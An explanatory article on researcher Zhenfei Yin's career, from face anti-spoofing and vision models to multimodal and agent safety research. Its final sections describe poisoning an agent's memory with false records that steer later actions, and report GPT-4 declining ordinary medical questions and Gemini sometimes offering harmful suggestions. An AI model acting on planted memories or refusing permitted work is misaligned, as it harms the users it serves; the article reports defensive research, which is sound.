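# Zhenfei Yin: career and research at SenseTime, Shanghai AI Laboratory, Sydney and Oxford

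## Education and work at SenseTime, 2015 to 2022

Zhenfei (Jeremy) Yin is a machine-learning researcher whose papers range from detecting fake faces to building AI systems that help with science. Yin has been a postdoctoral researcher in the Department of Engineering Science at the University of Oxford since March 2026, advised by Philip Torr.

Some terms come up throughout Yin's work. A multimodal model takes in or produces more than one kind of data, such as text, images and 3D scans. An AI agent is a system that uses a model to take actions over several steps, for example with tools or a web browser. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. A foundation model is a large model trained once on broad data and then adapted to many tasks.

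Most of the papers have many authors, sometimes dozens, so a name on the list shows little about what that person did. Yin marks roles in the CV with symbols. An asterisk means equal contribution, usually among the authors listed first. A double dagger marks the corresponding author, who is responsible for the paper and is often a senior member of the team. A single dagger marks a project lead, whom Yin defines as someone who co-advises but is not the corresponding author. Yin also notes that some technical reports list authors alphabetically, so their order does not reflect contribution.

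### Degree and programming contests

Yin studied software engineering at Huazhong University of Science and Technology in Wuhan from September 2015 to June 2019 and captained a team there for the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), in which teams of three students share one computer and race to solve algorithmic problems. It is not quite clear how far Yin got as a competitor. The education entry in Yin's CV has "World Finalist", while the honours list has Yin as student coach, in 2018, of a team that finished 31st in the World Finals. Both entries may be true, but the CV gives no year for a final in which Yin competed, and Yin's homepage mentions the coaching and the captaincy but no such final.

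The two pages also differ on Yin's undergraduate adviser, listed as Kun Hu in the CV and Kun He on the homepage. Kun He is probably right. A Kun Hu co-wrote *B-VLLM* (2024) with Yin during Yin's doctorate, so the two similar names may have been mixed up in the CV.

Yin worked at SenseTime, a Chinese company that became known for face recognition and other computer vision, from June 2018 to July 2022, starting a year before finishing the degree. The CV lists one title for all four years, research manager in the artificial general intelligence (AGI) group, though an undergraduate is unlikely to have started with it. It names Junjie Yan as Yin's mentor.

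Yin describes the SenseTime work as multimodal foundation models, which fits the end of the period better than the beginning. The earliest papers are about photographs of faces, and the CV's publication list omits them. The *Zhenfei Yin* page on dblp, a computer-science bibliography, lists five papers on that subject between 2020 and 2023.

### Face anti-spoofing

Someone could get past face recognition on a phone or payment app by holding up a photograph of its owner. Face anti-spoofing is the task of deciding from a camera image whether a face is a live person's or a spoof, such as a printed photo, a picture on a screen or a mask.

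By 2020 some of the standard test sets had become too easy to be of much use. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2020) reported in *CelebA-Spoof* that an ordinary image classifier already reached 100% recall (the share of positive cases a system finds) on one set of 165 people and 99% on another of 55, with false positives held to 0.5%. Yuanhan Zhang and Yin, who contributed equally, set out with five colleagues to build a much larger one. The corresponding author was Jing Shao, with whom Yin later wrote many papers.

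The live images came from CelebA, an existing collection of 202,599 photographs of 10,177 celebrities, from which the team removed 347 posters, advertisements and cartoons. To make the spoofs, the team chose up to 20 pictures of each person, preferring those with the largest faces, and turned these 87,926 pictures into prints, posters, paper masks, 3D masks, and images on phones, tablets and computers. Eight collectors photographed these props with 24 devices. They varied the angle and the shape of the prop, worked indoors and outdoors, and used normal, strong, back and dark lighting. Two more people checked and refined the labels.

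The finished dataset had 625,537 images, with about three spoofs for every live face. Its labels covered 40 facial attributes from CelebA, such as hair colour and expression, and added the type of spoof, the lighting and the setting. The earlier dataset with the most people in the team's comparison had 1,140.

The extra labels served a purpose in training. The team's network, AENet, has one shared body and several outputs. Its main output is the verdict, live or spoof. Other outputs predict the facial attributes, the spoof type and the lighting from the same internal features, and training minimises a weighted sum of all the errors:

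L = L(verdict) + 1 × L(face attributes) + 0.1 × L(spoof type) + 0.01 × L(lighting)

A fuller version also predicts a depth map, because a sheet of paper lacks the depth of a real face, and a reflection map, because screens and glossy prints reflect light. Each map adds a term with weight 0.1 to the training loss. Training the network to identify the type of spoof is meant to teach it cues that it might not learn from a yes-or-no label alone.

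Zhang and colleagues compared systems by averaging two error rates, the share of spoofs accepted as live and the share of live faces rejected. A plain classifier scored 3.8%. Adding the attribute, spoof-type and lighting outputs reduced the error to 2.85%, and adding the two maps as well reduced it to 1.63%. BASN, the best earlier method in the comparison, scored 2.6% with a model thirteen times as large. A network trained only on the extra labels, without the live-or-spoof label, did worse than the plain classifier, at 4.17%. But BASN had higher recall than AENet when false positives were held to 0.1%, at 90.9% against 87.3%.

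The project's contribution is clearer from a test on another group's data, CASIA-MFSD, a 2012 set of videos of 50 people that none of the networks had trained on. AENet's error rate there was 27.6% after training on an older dataset and 11.9% after training on CelebA-Spoof. The plain classifier reached 14.3% when trained on CelebA-Spoof, so most of the improvement came from the data and a little came from AENet's design. Even the best error rate, on a small and dated test, is far too high for a payment app.

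A public contest on the dataset followed, with a hidden test set. *CelebA-Spoof Challenge 2020 on Face Anti-Spoofing* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2021) reports that 134 participants registered and 19 teams made valid submissions.

Yin also competed in the Deepfake Detection Challenge in 2020. Facebook, now Meta, had launched the contest to identify videos with manipulated faces or voices. Yin reports on the homepage that the entry placed fourth among 2,265 entrants. Yin and teammates later released their solution as open source.

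### INTERN and general vision models

CelebA-Spoof followed the normal practice of its time, which was to collect data and train a model for a single task. INTERN was an attempt to move away from this practice. SenseTime (2021) announced it that November with Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Chinese University of Hong Kong and Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Yin was one of eleven equal first authors among the 27 authors, and Yu Qiao of Shanghai AI Laboratory was the corresponding author. The author list does not show which part of the work Yin did.

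The problem, as Shao, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *INTERN*, put it, was the cost of collecting and labelling new data for every new use. Their remedy was to give a single model general visual skills first, so that it could pick up each new task from few examples. They compared this to the way an intern learns a job, and named the stages accordingly:

1. In the amateur stage, the model learns from images paired with text, without any particular task in view. The team had collected 10 billion such pairs.
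2. In the expert stage, separate models each specialise in one type of task. For classification (naming what is in a picture) there were 36 million images in 115,000 categories. For detection (drawing boxes round objects) there were 3 million images, and for segmentation (assigning every pixel to an object) 143,000.
3. In the generalist stage, small connecting modules pass information between the experts, and joint training combines their skills in one model.
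4. In the adaptation stage, a user fits the general model to a task of their own.

The main claim was that INTERN, with only 10% of the training data for a new task, would in most cases beat other models that had all of it. To test this, the team froze each pretrained model and trained only a small output layer on top, using 26 public datasets. The main comparison was with CLIP, which OpenAI had trained on images and their captions. The table compares the largest INTERN model, with about a billion parameters, to the largest CLIP model tested. Higher is better except where noted.

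| Test | INTERN, 10% of data | CLIP, 10% of data | CLIP, 100% of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification, average accuracy on 20 datasets (%) | 84.4 | 75.0 | 82.9 |
| Object detection, VOC | 89.8 | 78.4 | 83.6 |
| Face detection, WIDER FACE (medium) | 94.2 | 89.6 | 89.9 |
| Pedestrian detection, CityPersons (miss rate, lower is better) | 10.5 | 19.1 | 16.2 |
| Segmentation, VOC | 77.3 | 65.2 | 68.7 |
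| Depth estimation, KITTI (error, lower is better) | 2.71 | 2.91 | 2.83 |
| Depth estimation, NYUv2 (error, lower is better) | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.39 |

INTERN's average lead of 1.5 points over CLIP in classification with full data comes almost entirely from one dataset, of aircraft models, on which INTERN scored 91.8% and CLIP 62.7%. Without that dataset, both models average about 84%. INTERN won on 13 of the 20 datasets and lost on seven, sometimes by a wide margin. On Stanford Cars, for example, it scored 75.4% and CLIP 88.7%. SenseTime's announcement said that INTERN "consistently" beat models with the full data. For classification, the technical report's wording, "in most cases", is more accurate. SenseTime also advertised a 40.2% cut in classification error against CLIP, but that figure comes from the comparison in which both models had 10% of the data.

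The other rows are stronger evidence, though the detection comparison favored INTERN, which had already learned from millions of images with boxes when CLIP had not. Segmentation and depth estimation are fairer tests because the generalist model in the table combined only the classification and detection experts, so both tasks were new to it. It still beat CLIP with full data by 8.6 points on segmentation and by a small margin on depth, which is decent evidence that the training produced skills that carry over. However, the saving in data applies only to the final task, and the earlier training still requires billions of image-text pairs and millions of labels.

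The large model's average classification accuracy rose from 80.4% after the amateur stage to 84.2% after the expert stage, but only to 84.4% after the generalist stage. The generalist stage was useful because it made a single model good at more kinds of task. In a smaller version of the model, the detection expert scored 87.7 on detection but just 53.9% on classification, while the generalist also scored 87.7 on detection and reached 74.3% on classification.

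Shao and colleagues acknowledged that their benchmark did not cover reasoning or video tasks such as locating an action in a clip. They also warned that others could use the models for surveillance or military purposes, and that the training images might include faces, licence plates and private documents.

Two projects in 2022 dealt with the data and tests that such general models need. Yuanhan Zhang was first author on both, and Yin was project lead, according to the CV. *Bamboo* (2022), by Zhang and nine co-authors, presented an image dataset built by active learning, in which an algorithm picks the images that would be most useful for people to label. By the time *V3Det* (2023) drew on it for another dataset, Bamboo held 69 million labels in 119,000 categories. *Benchmarking Omni-Vision Representation through the Lens of Visual Realms* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2022) introduced OmniBenchmark,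 which tests how well a model's general visual skills transfer to 21 non-overlapping subject areas, using 1,074,346 images of 7,372 concepts.

Newer systems have since overtaken all of these results. SenseTime released INTERN 2.5, a multimodal successor with 3 billion parameters, in March 2023 (SenseTime, 2023). In July 2026 the company published SenseNova-Vision, a single model for detection, reading text in images, segmentation, depth estimation and 3D reconstruction, according to TechNode's *SenseTime open sources SenseNova Vision unified vision model* (2026). Yin had left SenseTime in July 2022 for Shanghai AI Laboratory, its partner on INTERN, and started a doctorate at the University of Sydney the same month.

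## Doctorate in Sydney and multimodal models at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2022 to 2025

From July 2022 to December 2025, Yin was both a doctoral student in computer science at the University of Sydney, advised by Wanli Ouyang and Zhiyong Wang, and a Rising Star research fellow at Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute. According to Yin's homepage, Xiaoou Tang selected Yin for the fellowship. Tang was a co-founder of SenseTime, where Yin had previously worked.

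Yin's CV lists two mentors at the laboratory, Lei Bai and Amanda Shao. Bai finished a doctorate at the University of New South Wales in 2021, according to dblp's *Lei Bai 0001* page. Amanda Shao publishes as Jing Shao, and Shao's homepage uses both names. Shao and Yin had already worked together on CelebA-Spoof and INTERN.

Yin's thesis is titled "Exploring Multi-Modal Representation Learning for Embodied Agents". Representation learning means training a model to turn raw data, such as pixels, into numbers that are useful for other tasks. An embodied agent is an AI agent that acts through a body, either a robot or a character in a simulated world. The university's online repository does not seem to have a copy yet, so the papers are the best guide to what the thesis contains.

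In August 2023 Yin started Echo AI Talk, a weekly series of talks by young researchers, and in 2024 was a teaching assistant for a multimedia retrieval course at Sydney. From April 2025, a visiting fellowship at Oxford overlapped with both posts.

### LAMM

By early 2023 chatbots such as ChatGPT were good with text. OpenAI's GPT-4V and Google's Bard could also handle images, but neither company had released its model for academics to study and retrain. In *LAMM*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2023) released one of the first open alternatives, along with its training data, training code and a benchmark.

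Yin is the first of four equal first authors, and the paper has twelve authors. Bai and Shao were the corresponding authors, and both Sydney advisers are among the twelve. According to the acknowledgements, Yin and four others did the work as part of an internship at the laboratory, so the fellowship may have been closer to a student placement than to a staff job.

The model is built around Vicuna, an open language model with 13 billion parameters. Vicuna works on tokens (words or parts of words), each represented by a vector, which is a list of numbers. LAMM turns pictures and 3D scans into vectors of the same kind:

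1. The system divides the input into 256 pieces. An image becomes 256 small patches. A 3D scan is a point cloud, a set of points in space that trace the surfaces of a room or object, and a network called PointNet++ groups the points into 256 tokens.
2. CLIP, OpenAI's image model, converts each piece into a vector of visual features.
3. A projection layer converts these vectors into ones that Vicuna can process alongside word vectors.
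4. Vicuna receives the visual vectors and the written instruction in a single sequence, and writes its answer as text.

Training changed only the projection layer and some small additions to Vicuna called low-rank adapters, or LoRA. Where Vicuna would multiply its input x by a large matrix of weights W, the adapter adds a second term:

output = Wx + BAx

W stays fixed, and training adjusts only A and B, which are long and narrow. If W has 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, it holds 25 million numbers. With an inner dimension of 32, as in LAMM, A and B together hold 320,000. Training therefore required less than 24 hours of work for one A100 graphics processor. Images and point clouds had separate projection layers and adapters so that training on one would not interfere with the other.

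The training method was instruction tuning, which is further training on examples of instructions paired with good responses. The team assembled 186,098 pairs for images and 10,262 for point clouds, mostly by having OpenAI's GPT write the text. GPT never saw the pictures. It received captions, the coordinates of objects and the relations between them, along with an order to write as if it were looking at the scene. The image data had four parts:

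- 49,000 everyday dialogues about a picture
- 49,000 detailed descriptions
- 42,000 dialogues about facts, based on labels from the Bamboo dataset and the matching Wikipedia text
- 46,000 standard vision tasks, such as detection and counting, rewritten as a question and an answer

For the vision tasks, GPT wrote only templates, and the team filled in correct answers from existing datasets. This was the safest method because GPT had no chance to invent anything. The dialogues about facts look weaker. In one published example, the label is "Women in Belarus", and GPT's dialogue dwells on a legal charter of 1588, which nobody could learn about from a photograph. The dialogue also dates a celebration to 8 March, though the description given to GPT mentions only an annual celebration. Yin and colleagues checked a random tenth of the data by hand and warned that GPT's errors and biases could remain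 in the rest.

Teams behind similar models had mostly evaluated them with demonstrations and user studies. The LAMM benchmark instead used nine image tasks and three point-cloud tasks, with about 75,000 samples. The table shows the image results for models that were not trained on the dataset used in each test. Higher scores are better except for counting.

| Task and dataset | LLaVA | MiniGPT-4 | mPLUG-Owl | LAMM |
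|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the object, CIFAR-10 (%) | 60.8 | 46.2 | 42.5 | 37.9 |
| Drawing boxes round objects, VOC2012 (out of 100) | 1.4 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 7.2 |
| Science questions with pictures, ScienceQA (%) | 40.5 | 43.4 | 36.4 | 49.9 |
| Questions about diagrams, AI2D (%) | 18.1 | failed | 19.3 | 20.9 |
| Captions, Flickr30k (overlap with human captions) | 6.7 | 5.1 | 2.7 | 2.6 |
| Land use in aerial photos, UCMerced (%) | 47.0 | 33.6 | 32.5 | 18.2 |
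| Counting, FSC147 (average error) | 56.2 | failed | 60.7 | 46.9 |
| Reading text in images, SVT (%) | 37.8 | 17.0 | 30.4 | 29.1 |
| Is the person smiling, CelebA (%) | failed | 66.4 | failed | 57.5 |
| Hair colour, CelebA (%) | 46.4 | 43.5 | 40.9 | 57.0 |

LAMM had the best score on five of ten image tests, so Yin and colleagues' claim that it surpassed existing models on image tasks is too strong. All four models tested failed on an eleventh task, finding the joints of a human body.

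LAMM led in detection, but all the models did very poorly. It could often locate an object roughly but not draw a box around it. When asked only for a point inside the object, it was right 31.2% of the time, compared with 14.7% for the next best model. Further training on each test's own dataset raised LAMM's scores to 91.2% on CIFAR-10 and 74.3% on ScienceQA, but only to 13.5 on detection.

The 3D results were weaker still. LAMM correctly answered 26.5% of multiple-choice questions about scanned rooms, and 99.9% after training on the same dataset. The team suspected overfitting, in which a model learns patterns peculiar to a small dataset. LAMM could not locate objects from descriptions before such training, and scored 3.4 out of 100 afterwards.

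Other weaknesses included reading text, counting more than a few objects, and interpreting images unlike the training photographs, such as aerial views. These scores date from the first months of open multimodal models, three years before systems such as SenseNova-Vision.

The scoring method partly explains some of the low scores. In one CIFAR-10 test, LAMM was given a 32-by-32-pixel picture of a car and answered "Fiat 500L 2012" instead of the expected "car". Yin and colleagues took this as a sign that the model could make fine distinctions, and printed a photograph of the real Fiat for comparison. A confident guess seems at least as likely, since such a small image shows so little detail. But LAMM had plainly recognised a car, and a scoring method that extracts words from free text can easily miss that.

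### ChEF

In November 2023, *ChEF* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2023) proposed a more flexible way to test these models. Zhelun Shi had been one of LAMM's four first authors. Yin was a middle author this time, with no special role marked in the CV.

ChEF splits a test into four parts that an evaluator can swap separately: the dataset, the wording of the question, the method of getting an answer from the model, and the scoring rule. The method of getting an answer strongly affected scores. An evaluator can supply a list of possible answers and count the one to which the model assigns the highest probability as its choice, instead of letting it write freely. LAMM scored 80.7% on CIFAR-10 under ChEF's default settings, which use this method, against 37.9% in its own paper. Random guessing would score 10%, so LAMM was much better at recognising objects than its first result suggested.

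This method gave steadier scores when the wording of the question changed, but it also made some tests easier. In the detection test, a model chose among boxes that the evaluators had prepared instead of working out the coordinates itself. Even then, LAMM scored 29.6%, when guessing would score 25%. The method also differs from ordinary use, in which people do not normally give the model a list that includes the right answer.

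Shi and colleagues compared nine models and found that none was good at everything. Kosmos-2, which had been specially trained to locate objects, chose the right box 54.6% of the time but scored below chance on ScienceQA, partly because it had trouble with lettered options. ChEF did not test safety, which the Shanghai team took up in 2024.

### Octavius

One reason for such uneven results is that tasks can interfere with each other in training. A low-rank adapter is small, and a change that helps it draw boxes may undo one that helped it answer questions. *Octavius* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2023), on which Yin was project lead, demonstrated this by adding many detection examples to LAMM's training data. LAMM could learn detection from those examples alone, but with the mixed data its detection improved little and its question answering got worse.

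The team's solution was to give the model several adapters and a small network, called a router, that chooses between them. With four adapters, the output is

output = F(x) + g₁E₁(x) + g₂E₂(x) + g₃E₃(x) + g₄E₄(x)

where F is the original language model, E₁ to E₄ are the adapters, and g₁ to g₄ are weights that the router calculates from the user's question. The router keeps the two highest-scoring adapters and sets the other weights to zero.

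If someone asks for a box around every object in a photograph, the router might assign illustrative weights of 0.7 to adapter 1 and 0.3 to adapter 3. The model then uses those two adapters for the whole answer. For a question about the science behind the picture, the router might select adapters 2 and 4 instead. Training on that question would not change adapters 1 and 3, so it would not affect the box-drawing skill learned in those adapters.

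In detection, the share of objects the model found rose from 7.6% with a single adapter to 39.0% with the router and four adapters. Accuracy on ScienceQA also rose, from 40.3% to 47.0%, but accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 73.5% to 65.4%.

Chen and colleagues reported an overall improvement of about 20%, which appears to be the relative rise in the average of six image scores, from 38.3 to 46.3. About two-thirds of that rise came from detection, a task that had been failing, and gains elsewhere were smaller.

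Four adapters have four times as many trainable parameters as one, which could explain some of the improvement. The team tested this by shrinking the adapters until their total matched the single-adapter model. Detection still reached 25.4%, so the routing was useful there, but ScienceQA accuracy dropped to 37.7%, below the single adapter's score. Chen and colleagues concluded that the benefit went beyond extra parameters, which their figures support for detection but not for question answering.

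Adding more adapters did not help either. A version with eight found only 22.3% of objects, and the router in the four-adapter version ended up using just three.

Octavius could also take in point clouds, for which the team generated another 80,000 training pairs from scans of rooms. Training on images and point clouds together made the interference worse. With a router, the model found 34.3% of objects after joint training, compared with 39.0% after training on images alone. Without a router, it found only 2.6% after joint training. Chen and colleagues acknowledged that joint training could still reduce performance even with the router. They saw this as a problem for embodied agents in particular, which need several kinds of input.

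### MP5 and embodied agents

*MP5* (Qin, Zhou and colleagues, December 2023) presents an embodied agent for the video game Minecraft. It is the earliest paper on an embodied agent in Yin's publication list. Yin was again a middle author without a marked role.

One of the team's sample tasks was to kill a pig with a stone sword, in daytime, near water with grass next to it. MP5 had to make the sword first, which took several steps, and then check its surroundings for these conditions. It had to get this information from the image on the screen, whereas earlier Minecraft agents based on language models had often received it directly from the game's software.

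The system has five modules. The Parser breaks the task into smaller goals, and the Planner turns each goal into a list of actions. The Performer carries them out, using ready-made commands such as "move" and "craft". The Percipient is a multimodal model with much the same design as LAMM, retrained on Minecraft images, and it answers questions about what is on the screen. The Patroller decides which questions to ask the Percipient and checks whether an action has worked. GPT-4 served as the Parser, Planner and Patroller.

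MP5's main idea was to query only what matters for the current goal. The Patroller checks whether there is a pig, then whether there is grass, and so on, and the agent keeps looking until every condition holds. On tasks that required it to identify four to six things at once, MP5 succeeded 91% of the time, compared with 67.5% when the Percipient described the whole scene instead.

MP5 did much worse on long tasks, succeeding in 22% of games at the top level, which includes obtaining a diamond. It never succeeded at that level with GPT-3.5 as the Planner, so its performance depended a good deal on OpenAI's model. Qin and colleagues named this dependence as a limitation, along with having tested only in Minecraft.

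Yin's work soon extended to physical robots. In March 2024 Yin was project lead on *RH20T-P*, a dataset that breaks robot manipulation down into basic actions. That July, Yin co-organised a workshop on multimodal models and embodied AI at the International Conference on Machine Learning.

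## Research on the safety of multimodal models and agents, 2024 to 2026

In 2024 Yin joined several projects on whether multimodal models give harmful or untrue answers, most of them with Jing Shao's team at Shanghai AI Laboratory. Yin's earlier security work, CelebA-Spoof, dealt instead with people who held up fake faces. By 2025 the research was mostly about AI agents, which may buy something or move a robot arm before a person can step in, whereas a person can still decide what to do with a model's bad answer.

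### Comparing models across text, code, images and video

*From GPT-4 to Gemini and Beyond* (Lu, Qian and colleagues, January 2024) compared Google's recently released Gemini with OpenAI's GPT-4 and six open models. Yin was project lead, and Shao and Yu Qiao were the corresponding authors. Other people led the teams for each type of data, so Yin probably coordinated them. The 36 authors appear alphabetically by first name.

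The team wrote 232 test cases by hand. They covered text, code, images and video, and for each of these they tested general ability, causal reasoning and trustworthiness, an umbrella word for properties such as safety, truthfulness, fairness, robustness and privacy. Every model received the same prompt in a given case. The team ranked the models and converted the ranks into a score:

score = (n − average rank) / (n − 1) × 100

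Here n is the number of models. Scores range from 0 for a model that always came last to 100 for one that always came first. With four models, an average rank of 2 gives a score of 67. The score is only relative, so the best model in a poor group could still get 100. Each combination of data type and property also had only about 19 cases, too few for small differences to mean much.

In the written findings, a more capable model was not necessarily safer. Gemini Pro was better overall than Meta's open model Llama 2 at text and code, but worse at noticing discrimination, stereotypes or illegal behaviour in a prompt. When asked about chemistry, it often failed to recognise dangerous compounds, while GPT-4 and Llama 2 gave warnings. It wrote good code but tended to miss safety risks in the request.

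In one image test, GPT-4 described a blank picture as empty, while Gemini, LLaVA and Yin's own LAMM tended to describe things that weren't there. In the video tests, GPT-4 rejected inappropriate prompts in every scenario, while Gemini sometimes began its answer with a harmful suggestion. But some of GPT-4's caution made it less useful, because it also declined many questions about simulated videos and avoided a series of medical questions.

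A second project that spring extended ChEF, the Shanghai team's earlier evaluation method, to human values. *Assessment of Multimodal Large Language Models in Alignment with Human Values* (2024), on which Yin was a middle author, introduced Ch3Ef, a set of 1,002 human-annotated examples that test whether a model is helpful, honest and harmless. Like ChEF, it mainly has models choose among supplied answers rather than write their own.

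### SPA-VL and training on preferences

Tests like these can find unsafe answers but do not prevent them. *SPA-VL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced a large preference dataset for training models to avoid such answers. The dataset contains pairs of responses marked to show which is better. Yin was seventh of 13 authors, with no marked role. Yongting Zhang and Lu Chen were equal first authors.

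The team automated the whole process:

1. They drew up a list of 53 types of harm, in areas such as fraud, privacy and defamation, and searched the public LAION-5B image collection with six keywords for each type.
2. Google's Gemini wrote two questions and a statement to go with each image. Nearly half of these prompts were unsafe, according to an automatic safety classifier called MD-Judge.
3. Twelve multimodal models supplied answers. For each prompt, the team picked two answers at random from groups of models with different safety ratings.
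4. GPT-4V chose the better answer, considering both harmlessness and helpfulness. It judged each pair twice, with the order swapped, because models can favour whichever answer comes first.

This produced 100,788 examples, of which 93,258 were for training. MD-Judge rated 42.2% of the rejected answers and 11.7% of the preferred ones unsafe, so a preferred answer is the better of two but not necessarily safe. People who checked samples of GPT-4V's choices agreed with 94% to 98% of them, depending on the type of prompt.

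The team then used two methods to train LLaVA, an open multimodal model with 7 billion parameters. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, relative to the original model. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) trains a separate model to score answers, then trains the main model to earn higher scores. The table shows the share of harmful answers before and after training.

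| Test | LLaVA before (%) | After DPO (%) | After PPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmEval, the team's own test | 44.2 | 0 | 0 |
| MM-SafetyBench, harmful requests with images | 20.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| AdvBench, harmful requests in text | 98.1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| AdvBench, harder version | 99.8 | 0 | 2.1 |

HarmEval uses the same 53 types of harm as the training data, so a good result on it is the least surprising. The improvement was nearly as complete on MM-SafetyBench and AdvBench, which is much stronger evidence because other groups made those benchmarks.

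A model could reach an unsafe rate of zero by refusing everything, so helpfulness matters too. GPT-4 rated the answers to ordinary requests as more helpful as the amount of training data grew, and Zhang and colleagues reported no significant loss of general ability. With DPO, most of the safety gain came from the first 5,000 examples. The unsafe rate on HarmEval was 26.0% after about 1,000 examples, 1.9% after 5,000 and 0.4% after 10,000. The DPO results in the table match a run on about 30,000 examples, a third of the training set. Using the full 90,000 gave an unsafe rate of 0.75%, or two answers out of 265, so the extra data did not improve DPO's result on this test.

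Including answers from less safe models in the training data made the trained model safer. In a comparison with about 10,000 examples each, a model trained only on pairs from the three safest models gave harmful answers to 65.4% of the harder AdvBench requests, compared with 6.5% for a model trained on pairs from all 12 models. This is probably because a model learns little about what to avoid from two safe answers.

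### The 2024 workshop and the move to agents

In July 2024 Yin co-organised the workshop *Trustworthy Multi-modal Foundation Models and AI Agents (TiFA)* at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). ICML's description of the workshop cites LAMM as an example of a multimodal model.

The organisers said they wanted to assess and reduce risks throughout a system's development and use, not only make models resistant to attack, and to combine technical work with governance and regulation. Topics included privacy, honesty, watermarks for AI-generated material and ways of removing knowledge from a trained model. Yin's papers on agent safety from the following year are narrower and almost entirely technical.

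### Agents with conflicting instructions

In a multi-agent system, each agent usually has a role and a set of rules, which should take priority over requests from users or other agents. These can conflict. For example, an agent told to ask for clarification when a request is vague might meet a user who forbids questions. In *Diagnose, Localize, Align*, Wan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied what happens inside a model during such conflicts and tried to make it follow the higher-priority instruction. Yin was a corresponding author.

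The method has three stages, as the title suggests. In the diagnosis stage, one language model writes a marking scheme for each task, and a second uses the scheme to score the agent from 1 to 5 on each of four points: whether it pursued the goal, stayed in its role, kept within its knowledge and obeyed its constraints. The average is the Contextualized Role Adherence Score (CRAS).

In the second stage, the team looked for the attention heads that respond to conflicting instructions. Attention heads are the components of a language model that determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. The team ran a model on pairs of inputs that differed only in whether the instructions conflicted, and measured how much each head's pattern changed. The heads that changed most were concentrated in layers 18 to 22 of Llama 3.1 8B and 19 to 23 of Qwen2.5 7B. Wan and colleagues call these the middle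 layers, which is roughly right for Llama, which has 32 layers. Qwen has 28, so its active layers are about three-quarters of the way through.

In the last stage, called SAIL, the team added low-rank adapters, the same kind of small trainable addition as in LAMM, to those layers alone. The preference data came from pairs of answers to the same prompt, with the higher CRAS deciding the winner. Training used a version of DPO that gives some tokens more weight than others. For an answer y, the model calculates

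R(y) = Σ cₜ × log [ p(yₜ) / p₀(yₜ) ]

where p(yₜ) is the probability that the model now gives to token t, p₀(yₜ) is the probability that the original model gave it, and cₜ is the token's weight. The sum runs over all the tokens in the answer. Training then minimises

loss = −log σ( β × [ R(preferred answer) − R(rejected answer) ] )

Here β is a scaling constant and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one. If every weight were 1, this would be ordinary DPO. In SAIL, each token's weight is the share of attention that comes from the conflict-sensitive heads, so a token with a weight of 0.6 counts three times as much as one with 0.2. According to the description of the experiments, however, the token-level rewards came from separate reward models, and it is not clear how these rewards relate to the attention-based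 weights.

The team tested two models in four multi-agent frameworks on four sets of exam-style questions, making 32 combinations. CRAS rose in 31 of them and accuracy in 29. Across all 32, CRAS rose by an average of 0.7 points and accuracy by an average of 1.4 percentage points.

The abstract's main figure, a 5.60% improvement in "instruction hierarchy compliance", is actually a rise in accuracy on medical questions from 29.2% to 34.8%, the largest of the 32 changes. It came from Llama in the AutoGen framework, a combination that performed very badly before training. It scored 21.4% on MMLU, a test with four options per question, where guessing would give 25%. Some of the gain may simply come from agents completing the task properly.

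The CRAS results are more relevant to conflicts, but CRAS was also used to pick the winning answers for training, so one would expect it to rise. The tests were ordinary exam questions, so they do not directly show how often an agent followed the right instruction in a conflict.

Accuracy on the medical questions rose to 34.8% with adapters in the selected layers, compared with 31.3% with adapters in randomly chosen layers and about 33% when training either all the layers or the second half. Giving every token the same weight gave 33.4%. Each part of the design seems to have added a little, but a simpler version would have achieved much of the gain. Both models were small, and larger ones may handle conflicts differently.

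### Protecting an agent's memory

Many agents store records of past tasks and look up similar ones when given a new task. Someone who adds false records may therefore influence what the agent does later. *A-MemGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a defence against this. Yin was a middle author, and Xinfeng Li of Nanyang Technological University was the corresponding author.

A false record can be hard to spot because it may look sensible on its own. The team's example is a note to always prioritise urgent-looking emails, which is reasonable advice unless an email is a scam. If the agent follows the note when handling a scam and stores the result as a success, the mistake becomes a precedent for the next one.

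A-MemGuard works on the assumption that most of an agent's memories are sound:

1. The agent retrieves several records related to the request, four by default.
2. It reasons about the request separately with each record, and the system reduces each line of reasoning to a chain of things and the relations between them.
3. The system compares the chains. If one differs too much from the rest, it drops the record behind it.
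4. It saves the faulty chain in a second memory of "lessons". Before acting, the agent compares its plan with these lessons and revises the plan if it resembles a past mistake.

In the email example, three records might lead the agent to check the sender, while the false one leads it straight to the scam. The agent would reject the false record because it disagrees with the other three, and would keep the reasoning from that record as a warning.

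The team tested this on two agents, one that answered general questions and one that worked with electronic health records, using two language models and two retrieval systems. The table shows attack success rates without and with A-MemGuard. The first column of results measures success at the retrieval stage, and the other two measure whether the attack affected the final result.

| Model and retrieval system | Health records, retrieval (%) | Health records, final result (%) | General questions, final result (%) |
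|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, DPR | 100 → 2.1 | 100 → 36.2 | 36.0 → 23.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, DPR | 100 → 2.1 | 100 → 36.2 | 48.1 → 42.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini, REALM | 100 → 2.1 | 100 → 12.8 | 28.2 → 18.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, REALM | 100 → 0 | 100 → 6.4 | 53.8 → 34.4 |

*A-MemGuard* reports a cut in attack success of "over 95%" in its abstract, including in the version published at ICML in 2026. That figure is correct for retrieval in the health-record test. The final attack success rate, which matters most to a patient or user, fell by between 64% and 94% with health records and by between 11% and 36% with general questions. A-MemGuard still stopped attacks on health records much better than the three other defences, which left the final success rate at or near 100% with GPT-4o-mini.

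In another experiment, the attacker could influence the memory only through normal conversation. The defence reduced attack success from about 67% to 26% with GPT-4o-mini and from 66% to 23% with Llama. The team also tried the defence in a group of agents that had received misinformation, and the share of tasks completed rose from 80% to 95%.

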